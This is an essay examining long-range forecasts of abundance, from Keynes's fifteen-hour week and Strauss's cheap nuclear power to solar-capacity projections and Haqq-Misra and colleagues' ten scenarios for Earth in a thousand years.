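No country has come close to a normal working week of fifteen hours. NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* finds that the world's adults average 24.5 hours of market work a week and that 59% of them have jobs, which comes to about 41 hours per worker.

Keynes's prediction of a fifteen-hour week by 2030 required working hours to fall faster than they had in his own time. Zilibotti reports that annual hours per worker fell by almost 30% in Europe and the United States between 1870 and 1930. According to Avenir Suisse, a full-time Swiss worker in 1930 worked roughly 47 hours a week. If hours had kept falling at the earlier pace, a full-time Swiss worker in 2030 would work about 26. To reach fifteen, people would also have to lose much of their interest in earning more.

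WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025) estimates that the average worker worked about 3,200 hours a year in 1800 and works about 2,100 now, while output per hour has risen from €0.70 to €16 at today's prices. At the old hours, today's worker would produce about €51,000 of goods and services a year instead of €34,000. People have therefore taken a little over a third of the possible gain in output as free time.

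In proportional terms, though, productivity rose 23-fold while hours fell by only a third. If hours kept responding to productivity in the same way, a fifteen-hour week would require output per hour to rise about another 2,000-fold. This is a poor forecast because the response has varied a great deal between periods and countries. WID.world attributes much of the fall in hours to trade unions and working-class parties, whose strength doesn't depend on productivity alone.

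Keynes's prediction looks more accurate if we count free time over a whole life. Zilibotti imagines a person who works Keynes's fifteen-hour week but has the working life and life expectancy of 1930. That person spends 7.6% of their waking hours after the age of fifteen in paid work. With the longer lives and earlier retirement of 2000, the figure is 14.4% for a 30-hour week, roughly typical of Europe, and 18.3% for a 38-hour week, roughly typical of America. By the same method, a 47-hour week in 1930 would have taken up 24%. By 2000, Europeans had gone nearly 60% of the way from that level to Keynes's figure, and Americans about a third.

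Crafts (2021) calculates in *The 15-Hour Week* that the time a person in Britain could expect to have outside paid work over a lifetime rose by 60% between 1931 and 2011, considerably more than Keynes would have expected, though some of that time goes on housework. Much of the increase comes from longer retirement rather than the shorter working hours Keynes predicted, and saving for retirement is one reason people cannot work fifteen hours a week now. Avenir Suisse's *The Figure* estimates that a 20-year-old student today will average about 20 hours of work a week over a lifetime, compared with more than 40 for someone born in 1930.

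Bibow doubts that Keynes meant fifteen hours to be the general norm by 2030, since the essay says that people will want some work "for many ages to come". This is a fair reading of a loosely worded passage, but it makes the prediction much harder to prove wrong.

### Why people went on working

One explanation is that inventors kept giving people new things to want. Robert Frank and Benjamin Friedman, both contributors to Pecchi and Piga's collection, argue that people may tire of more of the same product but still want new ones, such as the air conditioners, televisions and computers that did not exist in 1930. Others add that people want more medical care as doctors learn to do more. Frank also thinks Keynes defined relative needs too narrowly. Few people consciously want to outdo their neighbours, but nearly everyone wants good quality, and people judge the quality of a car or a school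 by comparing it with others nearby. If he is right, much ordinary spending serves needs that Keynes admitted might be insatiable.

Keynes may also have misjudged how people would behave once they were rich because, as Gary Becker and Luis Rayo suggest, he took the English gentleman as his guide. A gentleman's income came mostly from property, so he lost no income by taking an afternoon off, whereas a surgeon who does the same gives up more income the more she earns. Becker and Rayo point to citizens of Gulf states such as Kuwait and Qatar, who live largely on oil revenue and are said to work three or four hours a day, close to what Keynes predicted. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits their account well. It also suggests that fifteen-hour weeks are more likely where people own the source of their income than where they are well paid for their work.

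Richard Freeman argues that inequality also encourages long hours, because a wider gap between success and failure gives people more reason to work to get ahead. In the United States the highly paid now work longer than the poorly paid, reversing the old pattern. Freeman also thinks Keynes underrated work itself, since people make friends at work and around half of American workers have dated someone from the office. Edmund Phelps adds that people need new problems to solve.

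In the mid-1970s Britons, Germans and the French worked 5 to 10% more than Americans, but by about 2000 they worked only 70 to 75% as much. Europeans and Americans had the same consumer goods and the same human nature, so new wants and the pleasures of work cannot explain why their hours diverged. Economists disagree about whether the main cause is taxes, tastes or institutions. Bibow is unconvinced by the tax explanation and emphasises Europe's stronger protection for workers, more generous welfare states and lower inequality. Whichever explanation is right, a forecast based only on technology and capital could not have predicted the difference.

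### Too cheap to meter

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers in New York that their children could expect electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected people to travel quickly and safely over and under the sea, live far longer, and know of great famines only from history. Strauss did not say what kind of power station he meant, and some people think he had fusion in mind. Engineers who estimated reactor costs in those years mostly hoped that nuclear power would one day compete with coal.

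Electricity could be "too cheap to meter" without being free, because a supplier might charge each household a flat fee instead of measuring its use if an extra kilowatt-hour cost almost nothing to produce. Nuclear power comes fairly close to this, since the fuel costs only about half a cent per kilowatt-hour, but the plants are expensive. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in the American state of Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost around $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion. Spread over 40 years at 7% interest, that comes to almost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour before fuel and staff.

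South Korea has built reactors for far less, so the American cost is not a physical necessity. But Strauss's listeners could not have predicted their children's electricity prices from the cost of uranium. Some Australian households now get free electricity at midday, but they need a smart meter to qualify.

### The growth that stopped

Energy use per American had long been rising when Strauss spoke. It peaked in 1979 at nearly 12 kilowatts and has since fallen to a little over 9. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall treats this as the great failure of the period. Hall estimates that the energy available to civilization grew by about 7% a year for about three centuries, with about 2 percentage points of that coming from greater use per person. If use per person had kept growing by about 2% a year after 1979, the average American would now use about 29 kilowatts,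 and would reach Vernon and Dourado's 40-kilowatt superabundance in around 2040.

Hall blames excessive regulation, particularly of nuclear power, and a culture that came to see using energy as a sin. As evidence, he notes that the technologies science-fiction writers predicted but nobody delivered, such as flying cars, tend to need a lot of energy, while low-energy devices such as pocket computers have arrived.

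Other people see the same flat line as a success. American output per person has roughly doubled since 1979, so each unit of output takes well under half as much energy as it did then. A new American refrigerator uses about a quarter of the electricity of one from the early 1970s. Services have grown faster than heavy industry, and some factories have moved abroad along with their energy use, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it is.

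Energy use per person also stopped growing in Britain and Germany in the 1970s, which makes a purely American explanation unlikely. Oil prices rose steeply in 1973 and 1979, which gave people everywhere a reason to use less energy. When oil became cheap again in the late 1980s and the 1990s, American energy use per person made up much of its earlier decline but never passed its old peak. This suggests that most people already had about as much heating and driving as they wanted at those prices. Hall could reply that cheap petrol doesn't help people who want flying cars if nobody is allowed to develop them. Regulation may well have prevented some valuable uses of energy, but the lack of growth in energy use is weak evidence of how valuable they would have been.

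### Forecasts that were too low

Official forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power. The world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2009, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that it would have 244 by 2030. The world passed 244 in 2016. Even Greenpeace's projection of 921 gigawatts for 2030 was too low, since the world had about 1,400 by 2023.

Simple extrapolation would have predicted solar capacity more accurately than the International Energy Agency (IEA) did. Capacity had been growing by around 40% a year, and another fourteen years at that rate from 2009 would have brought it to about 2,500 gigawatts in 2023, nearly double the true figure. The IEA's projection implied about 110 gigawatts, too low by a factor of thirteen.

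A feedback loop drove this trend. Each time the total number of solar panels ever made doubled, the price of a panel fell by roughly 20%, which brought in more buyers, whose orders led to the next doubling. Reactors in the United States did not get cheaper as builders gained experience, although people had expected them to. Factories make identical solar panels by the hundred million, whereas builders assemble reactors on site, a few at a time and often to a changed design. A forecaster who asked how each technology gets cheaper would have had some reason to trust the solar trend more than the predicted fall in reactor costs.

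Even growth driven by a sound mechanism can't continue forever. Solar capacity grew by about 34% a year between 2009 and 2023. If it kept growing at that rate, by around 2070 solar panels would generate as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight.

### Dates without a test

A report for the World Future Society, an American association of futurists, predicted that the world would enter a post-scarcity age between 2050 and 2075. According to the report, scarcity raises the price of resources, which drives people to find more efficient technologies until costs fall almost to zero. Scarcity often does raise prices and lead to more efficient technologies, but the reward for reducing a price further shrinks as the price falls, so the process should stop well short of zero.

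The forecast is also hard to check, despite its dates, because post-scarcity has no agreed threshold. The forecaster could easily fix this by predicting that by 2075 at least 95% of households will be able to buy, for a tenth of their income, everything on the list of goods that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues used for a decent life.

A test of that kind would also make the forecast account for distribution, which Keynes left out. In Pecchi and Piga's collection, Robert Solow calls Keynes's lack of interest in the subject "a serious flaw". In Solow's extreme case, machines do nearly all the work and people can live only if they own some of the machines. Keynes's four-to-eightfold rise is an average, so it could have come true in a country where most people gained nothing. Anyone who forecasts abundance from an average is also assuming, usually without noticing, something about how people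 will share it.

Kardashev's forecast has a related weakness. He wrote that he could see "no reasons" why growth in energy use should slow substantially. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu argue in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* that he saw none because his projection was not connected to what people need. Energy use per person in the United States stopped rising fifteen years after he wrote, though there was plenty of coal left to burn.

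### Futures without forecasts

One reply to these criticisms is that the Kardashev scale can be used without forecasting anything. *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, the later paper on the luminosity limit, presents the scale in terms of physical limits, which hold whether or not a civilization ever approaches them. A limit can't be wrong about when something will happen, but it also can't help anyone decide how many power stations to build by 2050.

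Scenarios are more informative. Companies such as Shell have used them for decades to prepare for several possible futures instead of one, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues adapted the method to describe Earth in a thousand years. They asked three questions about society: whether resources are scarce, who rules (one person, a few, everyone or no one), and whether society is hierarchical. The answers can be combined in 16 ways. The answers to five questions about technology, such as how far it has spread through space and whether anyone planned its development, can be combined in 360 ways. Together, the two sets give 5,760 possible futures.

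The researchers then scored every pair of answers from 0 to 3 for consistency. Rule by one person, for example, does not fit with a society that has no hierarchy. They had Claude, a language model, write arguments for and against each pair, and they corrected its mistakes. This left three kinds of society and eleven kinds of technology. They discarded combinations that clashed and merged similar ones, which left ten futures. For each future, they worked out how many people lived on each planet, how those people met needs such as food and safety, and what they would have to build to do so.

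| Future | Are most resources scarce? | Population | Energy use compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | Yes | 400 million | 0.05 times |
| Restoration | No | 4 billion | 0.5 times |
| Golden Age | No | 10 billion | 1.3 times |
| Big Brother is Watching | Yes | 30 billion | 3 times |
| Ouroboros (before its next collapse) | Yes | 30 billion | 3 times |
| Out of Eden | No | 30 billion | 3 times |
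| Transhumanism | No | 40 billion | 5 times |
| Wild West | Yes | 100 billion | 13 times |
| Sword of Damocles | Yes | 200 billion | 33 times |
| Deus Ex Machina | No | 200 trillion | 17,000 times |

In five of the ten futures, resources are no longer scarce, and one of those five uses half as much energy as the world does today. Energy use grows at close to Kardashev's 1% a year only in Deus Ex Machina, where the growth comes from artificial minds that have left the Earth to humans.

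In all of their scenarios, Haqq-Misra and colleagues assume that each person uses 75 gigajoules of energy a year, about as much as the average person uses now. They argue that new uses for energy and better efficiency might cancel out. Each scenario's total energy use is therefore its population multiplied by 75 gigajoules a year, so the scenarios can't be used to test whether people would each use ten times as much energy if it were cheap. Both Hall's argument and Vernon and Dourado's depend on that claim.

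The method does not give probabilities either, so having half of the futures free of scarcity does not mean the chance of escaping it is 50%. The researchers left out human extinction, and they accept that another team following the same steps might imagine quite different worlds. A later paper in the series, also called *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, adds that the ten futures are not a complete set and that changing an assumption, such as the thousand-year limit, could produce others.

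The researchers made their most important choice about post-scarcity early, when they decided which answers were compatible. Their scoring eliminated every combination in which goods are plentiful and a few people rule, leaving only post-scarcity societies in which everyone shares power. As a result, none of the ten futures resembles Frase's rentism, where machines could supply everyone but their owners charge for each copy. Yet rentism is logically consistent, and patents already work in much the same way.
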